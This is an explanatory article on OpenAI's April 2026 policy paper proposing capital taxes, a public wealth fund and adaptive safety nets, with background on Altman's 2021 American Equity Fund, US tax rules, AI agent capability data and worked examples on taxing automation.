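# OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" proposals (April 2026)

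## Background: earlier plans for sharing the gains from AI, 2021 to early 2026

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* is a 13-page paper that the American AI company OpenAI published on April 6, 2026. It contains 20 policy ideas for an economy in which machines do much of the work people are now paid to do. They include higher taxes on capital, a national investment fund whose returns could go to every citizen, trials of a four-day week, and safety nets that expand automatically when disruption rises. OpenAI presents most of the ideas as options rather than demands. Some of them are older than the paper. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, proposed a similar national fund in 2021, with tax rates and a dollar figure. OpenAI then left redistribution almost entirely out of its 2025 policy papers.

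OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and is best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman co-founded it and has run it since 2019. Chris Lehane, who worked in the Clinton White House and later ran policy at Airbnb, leads its government relations. He signed the forewords to its January and June 2025 policy papers and was still its policy chief in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*).

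The April paper concerns a transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable people across most intellectual work. Industrial policy is deliberate government action to shape which industries grow and who gains from them. People usually associate the term with subsidies, tariffs or low-interest loans for favored industries, but OpenAI uses it in 2026 with more emphasis on who gains. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the company's argument that the case for leaving markets alone is strong in normal times, but that industrial policy has a part to play "when market forces alone aren’t sufficient". OpenAI's precedents are the Progressive Era and the New Deal, which gave Americans labor protections, safety standards and a social safety net.

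### How the United States taxes wages and capital

A payroll tax is a tax on wages that employer and employee both pay. Each pays 6.2 percent of wages toward Social Security, the public pension and disability program, up to a yearly ceiling ($184,500 of earnings in 2026). Each also pays 1.45 percent, with no ceiling, toward the hospital part of Medicare, the health program for older people. On a salary of $60,000, the worker and the employer each pay $4,590. High earners pay somewhat more toward Medicare, and employers pay a separate, smaller tax for unemployment insurance. Workers also pay income tax on their wages, at a top federal rate of 37 percent.

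Income from ownership is not subject to payroll tax. Companies pay a 21 percent federal tax on profits, and shareholders then pay tax on dividends and on capital gains, the rise in an asset's price between purchase and sale. The top rate on gains from assets held longer than a year is 20 percent, plus a 3.8 percent surcharge on high incomes. Owners pay tax on a gain only when they sell. If they die before selling, their heirs' taxable gain is counted from the asset's value at the time of death, so the earlier gain is never taxed as income.

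If income moves from wages to ownership, the government taxes it under different rules and partly for different purposes. OpenAI warned in its April paper that AI may expand profits and capital gains while the economy relies less on labor income, and that this "could erode the tax base" behind Social Security, Medicaid, SNAP and housing assistance. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* reproduces the passage.

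Of the programs on that list, only Social Security runs on the payroll tax. Medicaid, which provides health care to people on low incomes, SNAP, which helps them buy food, and housing aid all draw on general revenue, the federal taxes not set aside for a particular program (states share the cost of Medicaid). The largest source of general revenue is the individual income tax, which falls mostly on wages, so a lasting drop in wage income would hurt these programs too. Taxes on higher profits would make up some of the loss. Social Security is more exposed because it gets no share of the corporate tax, and its retirement fund is already short of money for reasons that have little to do with AI. InvestmentNews reports a Congressional Budget Office projection from February 2026 that the fund would run out of money by 2032.

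### Altman's plan of 2021

In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero and move power from workers to owners. The title refers to computer chips, which for decades doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing getting cheaper at that pace. He thought progressive income taxes had not worked very well against inequality and would work far worse once most jobs created little economic value. He therefore wanted to tax companies and land, which he expected to hold most of the wealth, and to make every adult citizen an owner.

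He proposed an American Equity Fund. Each company above a certain valuation, which he did not specify, would pay the fund 2.5 percent of its market value every year, payable in shares. He thought the easiest way to pay would be to issue new shares, which costs the company no cash but dilutes the existing owners. After ten years, the public would own roughly 22 percent of a company if nobody sold the shares. Owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of its value each year in dollars. Everyone over 18 would then receive a yearly distribution, partly in dollars and partly in shares, to use however they wanted.

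Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore. He also expected shared ownership to change politics, because citizens who held stock would want the companies to do well. For land, he drew on the nineteenth-century American economist Henry George, who argued that a plot gains value mostly from what society builds around it, so society has a fair claim to part of the increase.

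He estimated the payment at "about $13,500" a year for each adult. He valued US companies at $50 trillion and privately held land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double within ten years, to $160 trillion together. He then subtracted 15 percent because he expected the levy to depress prices, which leaves $136 trillion. A levy of 2.5 percent on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, compared with the roughly $4 trillion that the federal government collected in 2021. Divided among 250 million adults, it comes to $13,600 each, of which $8,500 would come from companies and $5,100 from land.

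Altman called the plan a conversation starter and went through a good many of its problems himself:

- Companies might move abroad to escape the levy, so he suggested applying it according to the share of revenue they earn in America.
- They might stay private. Private companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue could therefore let the tax build up for a limited time until they list their shares, or settle in cash. (That rule would by now catch OpenAI.)
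- Voters might keep raising their own payments, and he wanted a constitutional amendment to fix the permitted range of the tax.
- People might sell or borrow against their future payments, which he would forbid.

The levy also gives companies a reason to pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it in growth. He considered this a larger problem than companies moving offshore, and he left it unresolved.

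### How the assumptions have held up

The ten years run to 2031, and so far the value of American companies has grown faster than Altman assumed. Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market* (2026) puts listed American companies at $40.7 trillion at the end of 2020 and $52.3 trillion a year later, so Altman's $50 trillion was slightly high for March 2021 but reasonable. By September 30, 2026, the total was $78.7 trillion, a figure also given in *Research Quarterly* (2026) from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body. Doubling from $50 trillion at a steady rate over the ten years would have brought the total to about $73 trillion by then. Part of the growth comes from newly listed companies, including SpaceX, so it overstates what existing shareholders gained. At those prices, and after subtracting Altman's 15 percent, the levy on companies alone would raise around $1.7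 trillion a year, or $6,700 for each of the 250 million adults he assumed.

Land is harder to check because nobody publishes a regular figure for all private land. The starting value looks reasonable. Larson (2015), an economist at the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimated that all land in the lower 48 states was worth about $23 trillion in 2009, near the bottom of the housing slump, including $1.8 trillion of federal land. The doubling looks doubtful. The Federal Reserve's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Real Estate at Market Value, Market Value Levels* (2026) shows that real estate owned by households and nonprofits rose from $43.5 trillion at the end of 2021 to $52.1 trillion at the end of 2025. That is a 20 percent rise in four years, compared with the 32 percent needed to be on pace to double in ten. The series includes buildings as well as land.

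Federal Reserve data on land alone are mixed. Over the same four years, farmland rose 30 percent in value (*Farm Business (Included in Nonfinancial Corporate and Noncorporate Business Sectors)*, 2026), while land belonging to unincorporated businesses fell 11 percent (*Nonfinancial Noncorporate Business; Land at Market Value, Level*, 2026).

The 15 percent fall in asset prices is probably the weakest number in Altman's essay. An asset that yields 4 percent of its price each year, with payouts growing at a steady rate, would have to yield 6.5 percent under a permanent 2.5 percent levy to leave a buyer equally well off. Its price would therefore have to fall by 2.5/6.5, or 38 percent, which would cut the payment from $13,600 to about $9,800. A 15 percent fall would fit an asset that yields about 14 percent a year, far more than shares or land usually do. Altman did expect AI to speed up growth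 and other taxes to shrink over time, and either would support prices, but he did not show how he got to 15 percent.

Altman's case depended heavily on goods getting cheaper. He wrote that redistribution alone would not work if housing, health care and higher education kept getting more expensive, and that $13,500 would buy much more in ten years. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that consumer prices in October 2026 were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier. This is the opposite of the decline Altman described, but one year's inflation does not settle how AI will affect costs by 2031.

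Growth is more ambiguous. Altman proposed phasing in the levy, with the full 2.5 percent applying only once GDP had risen by 50 percent from the day the law passed, and he expected "extremely rapid" growth once AI began to arrive. (He seems to have meant GDP in current dollars, so inflation would count toward the 50 percent.) Equibles' *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)* (2026), a copy of the official series, shows the economy growing about 17 percent after inflation between the first quarter of 2021 and the third of 2026. That is a little under 3 percent a year, starting from a pandemic recovery, which is healthy but well short of what he had in mind. Growth was faster in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, and Brown attributes part of the upward revision to investment in AI.

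His predictions about the technology were more accurate than those about the economy. He predicted that AI would start reading legal documents and giving medical advice within five years, and well before March 2026 it was doing both. He expected it to do assembly-line work within ten years and make scientific discoveries only in the decades after that, but AI systems were already producing new scientific results in 2026.

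Altman's views on how to share the gains also changed. He had backed a trial of regular cash payments, which gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot. In 2024 he suggested "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of the computing power behind an advanced AI model to use, sell or give away. According to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, he told an interviewer on April 30, 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's paper came out, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as he once had, because fixed cash payments would not be enough to deal with concentrated wealth. He still supported ownership, the core of his 2021 essay, as a way to share the gains.

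### OpenAI's policy papers of 2025

Little of this appeared in OpenAI's official positions in 2025. *AI in America*, the "Economic Blueprint" it published that January, treated AI as a race with China that the United States "can and must win" with chips, data, energy and talent. OpenAI warned that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects and would flow to Chinese-backed ones if America did not attract it. The paper compared AI to the early car industry, which Britain had held back by requiring a man with a flag to walk ahead of each vehicle, while American officials built roads.

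OpenAI asked for faster permits in special "AI Economic Zones", much more federal spending on power lines, freedom to train models on publicly available information, and a voluntary federal testing scheme whose participants would be exempt from state rules on the same risks. It also wanted the federal government to take on some of the financial risk of construction by promising to buy what new projects produce and supporting their borrowing. These requests were traditional industrial policy, in that they directed public support to the industry.

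The Blueprint discussed workers mainly in terms of jobs and training. Lehane wrote in the foreword that "shared prosperity is as near and measurable as the new jobs and growth" from building infrastructure, which OpenAI expected to create tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs. The Blueprint also proposed creating a national AI education strategy and requiring AI companies to give public universities meaningful amounts of computing power. It did not propose new taxes or payments to citizens.

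OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025) keeps most of this agenda. It also proposes a national reserve of computing capacity, modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, and promotes Stargate, the company's $500 billion data center program. But its section on a "Shared Prosperity Model" makes an argument for redistribution that the Blueprint lacks: "Since everyone contributes to AI’s outputs, everyone should benefit from them". OpenAI meant that AI systems learn from what society as a whole has produced.

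The measures under that heading are modest compared with the argument. OpenAI offered AI courses in towns that host Stargate sites, and computing grants for approved local organizations in exchange for research incentives or matching public money. Its only financial idea was the "AI trust", a locally governed endowment that would give host communities a share in a project's financial success. The precedent was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which shares the state's oil revenue with its residents, although OpenAI suggested that AI trusts might expire after a time to keep them efficient and out of politics. OpenAI didn't say how much a project would pay in. Families in counties without a data center would have received nothing from such a trust. Neither 2025 paper discusses what should happen to people who lose their jobs to AI.

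Ten months later, OpenAI wrote that "incremental policy updates won’t be enough" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the April paper. The company had earlier offered host communities a stake in AI's growth, and it now proposed one for every citizen. It had been silent on taxes, but now wrote that policymakers "could rebalance the tax base" toward capital gains at the top, corporate income or lasting profits from AI, a passage that Fortune (2026) quoted on the day of publication. The paper's authorship may explain some of the change. In a discussion that OpenAI posted on its forum, one participant described working on a policy document for the first time and said that the company's researchers had been involved "so early and deeply".

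But the April paper is more cautious than the 2021 essay. Altman had proposed a compulsory levy and named a rate, a tax base and a yearly sum. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to finance the fund, so Gardels used Altman's 2.5 percent as an example of how it might be done. By June, Fortune (2026) was describing a version in which the companies would donate the shares.

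## What OpenAI published on April 6, 2026

The paper's full title is *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First*. It is 13 pages long, with little more than half a page for each idea. OpenAI credits the paper jointly to its policy and research teams, and names no individual authors in its announcement or in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the accompanying issue of its policy newsletter. Most of the text concerns the United States, although OpenAI wrote that the solutions "must ultimately be global", a line quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*.

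In the newsletter, the company called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited readers to build on them, challenge them or choose among them. It opened an email inbox for comments, announced discussions starting in May at a new workshop in Washington, and offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By June 9, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun reviewing grant candidates. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a September 2 paper addressed to ministers of the G20 group of large economies, still described the ideas as "exploratory options" that others could combine or reject.

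### Altman's interview with Axios

On the day of publication, the news site Axios ran a column by Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei about a half-hour interview with Altman. Axios (2026) paraphrased him as saying that superintelligence was so close and so disruptive that America needed a new social contract. The columnists compared its scale to that of the Progressive Era, the reform period of the early 1900s, and the New Deal, the federal government's response to the Great Depression. The comparison does not come up in the 22-minute video of the conversation, Axios' *OpenAI’s warning*, but OpenAI makes it in the paper.

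Altman was more tentative on camera than the column suggests. When Allen introduced the paper as a very ambitious new agenda, he replied that "agenda" was too strong a word and that some of the ideas would turn out to be bad. He also said "we may be wrong", explaining that the technology could develop as OpenAI expected while society took much longer to adapt to it.

Allen asked which ideas were most doable. Altman put energy first, because building more of it to hold down electricity prices already had a lot of political support, and he expected something to happen on privacy too. He thought audits of the most advanced models were harder, since too many rules and too few both have drawbacks. He put changes to the tax system or the wider economy last, though these were the proposals that made the headlines. He placed them inside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can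 discuss without looking extreme, "but near the edges". He said both parties had been more receptive than he expected. One senior Republican policy figure, whom he would not name, had told him that capitalism depends on some balance between labor and capital and that AI could tip it much too far toward capital.

Altman's most urgent concerns were cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he thought a world-shaking cyberattack within the year was "totally possible". Allen also asked him for the case against nationalizing OpenAI and its competitors. Altman answered that in another era the government would have built this technology itself, as it did with the Apollo program, but that this was unlikely to work today, which he found sad. He wanted a very close partnership between government and private developers instead.

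### The argument for a new industrial policy

OpenAI starts from a forecast of superintelligence, which it defines as systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them", as quoted by The Decoder. This is a demanding standard because AI tools also improve people's performance. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) pointed out on April 6 that no such system existed yet. OpenAI claimed that the transition to superintelligence had begun. It said the most advanced systems had gone from doing tasks that take people minutes to doing tasks that take hours, and would soon carry out projects that take people months if progress continued.

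OpenAI warned that the profits from AI may "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", even as the technology spreads. Using AI does not guarantee a share of the gains. An accountant, for example, might use a cheap AI model every day and still lose most of her clients to it. The paper therefore includes measures on ownership and taxes as well as access.

OpenAI then argues that markets alone will not fix this, because superintelligence will create opportunities and risks that existing institutions cannot handle. It cites the Progressive Era and the New Deal as evidence that democracies can respond to a new kind of economy by building new institutions. Both came decades after factories began to change how Americans worked, so they are weaker evidence that democracies respond in time. OpenAI acknowledges that the speed of change is different now and treats this as a reason to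 start early.

Even if every step so far is right, it only shows that some new policy is necessary. It doesn't settle whether a tax on capital is better than a wealth fund, or how large either should be. OpenAI fills part of that gap with three principles, which Gardels reproduces at length:

- **Share prosperity broadly.** Living standards should rise through lower costs, better health and education, and more security. If AI ends up serving a few people while most lack access and influence, OpenAI writes, "we will have failed to deliver on its promise".
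- **Mitigate risks.** The risks include economic disruption, misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and loss of control over the systems themselves. OpenAI wants regulation that protects children and national security without entrenching the companies already in the lead.
- **Democratize access and agency.** People should have AI that is useful, affordable and private. OpenAI does not promise them the most powerful models, some of which may need restrictions for safety.

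The access principle therefore offers less than equality. If the most powerful models also bring in the most money, people with access only to ordinary ones could fall behind, and the taxes and the fund would have to make up the difference.

### The 20 ideas

OpenAI divides the ideas into two parts. It often doesn't say who should act, and in those cases the second column lists whoever would have the power to. A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable models.

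**Building an open economy (11 ideas)**

| Idea | Who would act | Rate, sum, date or legal instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Worker voice: a formal say in how AI enters the workplace | Employers | None |
| AI-first entrepreneurs: help for workers starting AI-based businesses | Government, worker organizations | Micro-grants and model contracts; no sums |
| Right to AI: affordable access and training | Government, AI companies | None |
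| Modernize the tax base: rely more on capital and AI profits | Government | Kinds of tax; no rates |
| Public Wealth Fund: a stake in AI growth for every citizen | Government, AI companies | A national fund; no size or source of money |
| Grid expansion: more power lines, sooner | Government, energy and AI companies | Public-private partnerships; no sums |
| Efficiency dividends: AI savings passed on as time, pay or benefits | Employers, unions | Pilots of a 32-hour or four-day week at full pay; no dates |
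| Adaptive safety nets: support that grows with disruption | Government | Automatic triggers; no thresholds |
| Portable benefits: health care, pensions and training that follow the worker | Government, employers | None |
| Human-centered work: more jobs in care, education and community services | Government | A "family benefit" for caregivers; no amount |
| Scientific discovery: a spread-out network of AI-equipped laboratories | Government, universities, hospitals | None |

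**Building a resilient society (9 ideas)**

| Idea | Who would act | Rate, sum, date or legal instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems: defenses against misuse in areas such as biology | AI companies, government as a buyer | Procurement, standards and insurance; no sums |
| AI trust stack: ways to verify the origin of AI content and actions | AI companies, government | None |
| Auditing regimes: checks before and after release of the riskiest models | Government, auditors, frontier AI companies | Audits; no numerical cutoff |
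| Containment playbooks: plans for dangerous systems already at large | Government, AI companies | None |
| Mission-aligned governance: public accountability inside companies | Frontier AI companies | Public benefit corporations; no set level of giving |
| Guardrails for government use of AI | Government | Updates to the Freedom of Information Act and records rules |
| Public input on how AI should behave | AI companies, government | Published behavior rules ("model specs"); no dates |
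| Incident reporting, including near-misses | AI companies, a designated authority | No deadline for reports |
| International network of AI institutes | Governments | Shared protocols, perhaps a formal framework later |

The 32-hour week is the only measure given a number in either the newsletter or The Decoder's account. Neither account contains a tax rate, a payment or a start date, so Axios overstated the paper's detail when it called it a detailed blueprint for how government should tax and redistribute. OpenAI is more specific about which companies and models its safety rules would cover. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, it says audit requirements should apply "only to a small number of companies and the most advanced models". It also describes the dangers that would make a model subject to those requirements.

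Some coverage also made the options sound like demands. For example, The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's phrase was "taxes related to automated labor", which it suggested as one possibility among several.

Nearly all of the 20 ideas involve government. AI companies could start on a few by themselves, such as publishing the rules for how their models should behave or becoming public benefit corporations, which commit in their charters to a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI is already a public benefit corporation. Any employer, including OpenAI, could try a four-day week. In its announcement, OpenAI committed only to collecting comments, paying for research and hosting discussions.

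The ideas also differ in how much they depend on the forecast. A safety net with automatic triggers would cost little extra if mass disruption never arrives, and new power lines would be useful even with today's AI. OpenAI's case for a large shift of taxation from wages to capital is weaker if wages hold up.

### The capability forecast by late 2026

OpenAI's own research staff provide the most direct test of the claim that AI is moving from hours to months. They hand work to coding agents, AI systems that plan a task, use software tools and keep going without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long a person would need for them and estimates how often the agents finish with nobody stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures that the company published on November 18:

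| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Taken at face value, the length of work they can manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the gain could come from people learning which jobs to hand over. Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

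The agents get further with human help. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

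On these figures, AI agents are not yet close to completing projects of a month or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had found that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If OpenAI's agents finish three-hour tasks about half the time and improve at that pace, they would need almost six doublings to reach a working month of 170 hours, which would take roughly two years, until the autumn of 2028. The real date could be much earlier or later, because METR's pace comes from test tasks and OpenAI's success rates come from everyday research.

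Figures on what people ask agents to do look more dramatic but are easy to misread. In *The Participation Economy*, OpenAI reported that between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users of Codex, its coding agent, who had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours rose from just above zero to over 25 percent. More than 80 percent had requested work that would take a person over 30 minutes, and 70 percent had requested work that would take over an hour. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and outside academics, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues likewise found that the share of individual users requesting more than eight hours of work had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

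These figures describe requests, and OpenAI states that they do not measure completed work or time saved. A user is counted after one long request, even if the agent fails at it and all their other requests take five minutes. An AI model estimated the hours from a random sample of 0.1 percent of users. The figures are good evidence that people now trust agents with bigger jobs. The success rates among OpenAI's researchers are better evidence of whether agents complete those jobs, although these researchers are expert users with unusually good access.

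AI models' judgment is improving more slowly than their execution. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 and added more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for the test, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI researchers complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

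Altman's shorter-range forecast has held up well. He told Axios in April that scientists would soon say the next class of models had helped them make the most important discovery of their decade. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

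There is much less evidence on how quickly all this will reach the rest of the economy, which was Altman's own reservation. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. That suggests agents can substitute for a good deal of skilled labor, at least in a laboratory that builds them. But the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $50,000 over a working month, and few employers could spend that much on each employee. Use elsewhere is already uneven. OpenAI found in June that the top tenth of client firms by AI use generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January.

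## Taxing capital and automated labor more, and wages less

In a passage quoted by CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, OpenAI wrote that policymakers could rely more on "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", on corporate income, or on "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns". They could also explore "taxes related to automated labor". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* points out that OpenAI did not propose a way of collecting the money.

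"Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" states more firmly that higher taxes on capital "should be paired with wage-linked incentives" for companies that keep, retrain and invest in workers, "similar to existing R&D-style credits". The federal research credit lowers a company's tax bill by a percentage of its research spending above a baseline. A wage-linked credit might do the same for payroll or training. The passage does not mention cutting payroll tax or income tax on wages, so the credit is its only proposal that would make people cheaper to employ.

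### One employee, replaced by software

Suppose a company replaces an employee who earns $100,000 a year with an AI service that costs $40,000. The employee cost $107,650 with the employer's half of the payroll tax, so the company saves $67,650. The government loses $15,300 in payroll taxes, counting both halves. But the company's savings add to its profit, which is taxed at 21 percent, so it owes $14,207 more in corporate tax. Counting only those two taxes, the government is only about $1,100 worse off.

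But she also stops paying income tax. A single person with the standard deduction and no other income would owe $13,170 on that salary in 2026. The AI vendor also pays tax, but only on its profit. If a quarter of the $40,000 is profit, the vendor owes $2,100.

That leaves the shareholders of both companies with $61,343 after corporate tax. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes an effective tax rate of 9 percent on capital gains because many owners sell late or never.

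| Federal tax | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Payroll tax for Social Security | −$12,400 |
| Payroll tax for Medicare | −$2,900 |
| Employee's income tax | −$13,170 |
| Employer's corporate tax | +$14,207 |
| Vendor's corporate tax | +$2,100 |
| Shareholders' tax, at 9 percent | +$5,521 |
| **Total** | **−$6,642** |

Social Security and the hospital part of Medicare lose the whole $15,300, while general revenue gains $8,658. Contrary to OpenAI's warning, this example leaves more money for Medicaid, SNAP and housing aid, though the former employee may now need those programs.

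If she finds another job at $60,000, she pays $14,200 in payroll and income tax, and the government as a whole comes out $7,558 ahead, though Social Security is still $4,960 short. If instead she stays out of work and competition forces her old employer to pass the entire saving on to customers, the employer has no extra profit to tax. The federal loss grows to about $25,700 a year, before counting any tax on what customers do with the money they save.

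In this example, a wage-linked credit would have to exceed half her salary to change the company's decision, because replacing her is worth $53,443 a year to the company after corporate tax. A credit of 10 or 20 percent would only save jobs that a machine can do slightly more cheaply. Companies would also claim the credit for people they were going to keep anyway, unless Congress found a good baseline for excluding them.

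### The same problem across the whole economy

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner are economists who work on the federal budget, and Elmendorf used to run the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). They started from the CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent three decades later, and worked out how four AI scenarios would change it.

In the most disruptive scenario, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than the CBO expects, and GDP ends up 35 percent higher after 30 years. Unemployment rises by two points, and the share of people in the labor force falls by four points. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households.

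Dynan and colleagues estimated the tax rate on that income by splitting it in half. One half is income from new investments that earn just enough to cover their financing costs. It is taxed at about 10 percent, a rough average of the CBO's figures for equipment (6 percent) and buildings (21 percent). The other half is income from existing assets and unusually high profits. It is taxed at about 28 percent, which is the 21 percent corporate tax plus 9 percent of what remains. They lowered the 19 percent average to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. The richest fifth currently pays an average federal rate of 25.9 percent on all its income.

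At the lower rate, the national debt in three decades would be about 126 percent of GDP, which is 49 percentage points below the CBO's projection. If the same households received the extra income as a mixture of wages and capital income, the debt would be about 81 percent of GDP, or 94 points below the projection. The difference of about 45 points indicates how much the taxation of capital could matter.

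Debt is lower than projected in both cases, so faster growth more than makes up for the lighter taxation. This complicates OpenAI's warning about an eroding tax base. But much of the improvement comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy. In the mildest scenario, where everyone's income rises in proportion, debt falls by 39 percent of GDP. Slower spending growth accounts for 30 points of that, and higher revenue relative to GDP for only 2. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise with prices and would fall further behind wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would allow all of this. They also did not estimate the extra benefits that people without work would claim.

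### Does the tax code already favor machines?

OpenAI's case for taxing capital rests on a future shift in income. A separate argument is that the United States already taxes labor too heavily compared with capital. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that labor faces an effective tax rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate for software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reforms. More generous write-offs explain about half of that decline.

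In one economic model, companies assign each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. For some tasks the machine is barely cheaper, so automating them adds little to productivity. Society can still lose a lot when the displaced worker stops producing, because taxes and other frictions have already pushed employment too low. Preventing a little of this automation therefore raises employment and sacrifices almost no productivity. Self-checkout machines are a common example, although Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that cashiers freed from the checkout can do other productive work.

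In the model, the best tax rates are 18.22 percent on labor and 26.65 percent on capital. Moving to them would raise employment by 4.02 percent and cut the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent. Overall welfare would rise only slightly, by the equivalent of 0.38 percent of consumption.

If Congress left those two rates alone, the best remedy would be a 10.15 percent automation tax. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent, and employment would rise by 1.14 percent. If Congress could also lower the tax on capital, the best combination in the model would be to cut that tax from 10 to 8.39 percent and set the automation tax at 12.9 percent. This combination is meant to discourage companies from replacing people where machines are only slightly cheaper, while encouraging them to use machines where machines are clearly better.

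These results do not support adopting all of OpenAI's options at once. In their main model, Acemoglu and colleagues find no reason for an automation tax once labor and capital are taxed at the best rates. A tax of 10 or 13 percent also would not have saved the job of the employee in the example, since the AI service cut the cost of her work by 63 percent. If AI is much cheaper than people at most of what it can do, few jobs are close enough in cost for such a tax to make a difference.

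In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, the tax analyst Adam Michel says he thinks the comparison between labor and capital is wrong. He attributes the low tax rate on capital largely to timing. Companies deduct wages in the year they pay them, and letting them deduct a machine's price immediately treats capital the same way.

Suppose investors require a 10 percent return, and a company buys a machine for $100 that brings in $110 a year later. Deducting the full price immediately saves the company $21 at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. The tax on the $110 is $23.10 a year later, which is worth $21 today, so the company pays no net tax over the life of the machine. If the machine brings in $200 instead, the tax is worth $38.18 today, and the company pays $17.18 after the deduction, which is 21 percent of the profit above what investors required, both in today's value.

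Both sides are partly right. A low rate is right for a machine that only just pays for itself, which is the kind that matters in the model of marginal automation. Michel calculates that the top combined rate on very high profits is about 40 percent for a shareholder who receives them as taxable dividends. That is close to the top rate of 40.8 percent on labor income, but shareholders who never sell their shares pay much less.

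Interest deductions weaken Michel's claim of equal treatment. Companies that borrow to invest can often deduct the interest as well as write off the asset early. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that this combination can turn the tax on a marginal investment into a subsidy.

Researchers also disagree about whether income has begun to move toward capital. Acemoglu and colleagues report that labor's share of income in private business outside farming fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017. Michel uses a measure for the whole economy, after taxes and depreciation, and finds labor's share within its historical range around an average of 69 percent. His measure is closer to the income people can spend. OpenAI's argument is mainly about what more capable AI will do, and neither figure is much help in predicting that.

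### Four ways to tax automation

A tax on profits does not necessarily discourage automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a simple proof. If a company chooses how much to automate in order to maximize its profit π, a tax at rate *t* leaves it with (1 − *t*)π. The same amount of automation maximizes both, so the tax does not change the company's choice. In the example, replacing the employee is profitable at a tax rate of 21 percent and would still be profitable at 50 percent. The paper contrasts this with a charge on each automated task, which makes the machine more expensive relative to the worker. The proof assumes a tax on pure profit, but a real corporate tax can discourage investment when companies cannot deduct all their costs.

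OpenAI did not choose among the possible charges on automation. Each has its own problems.

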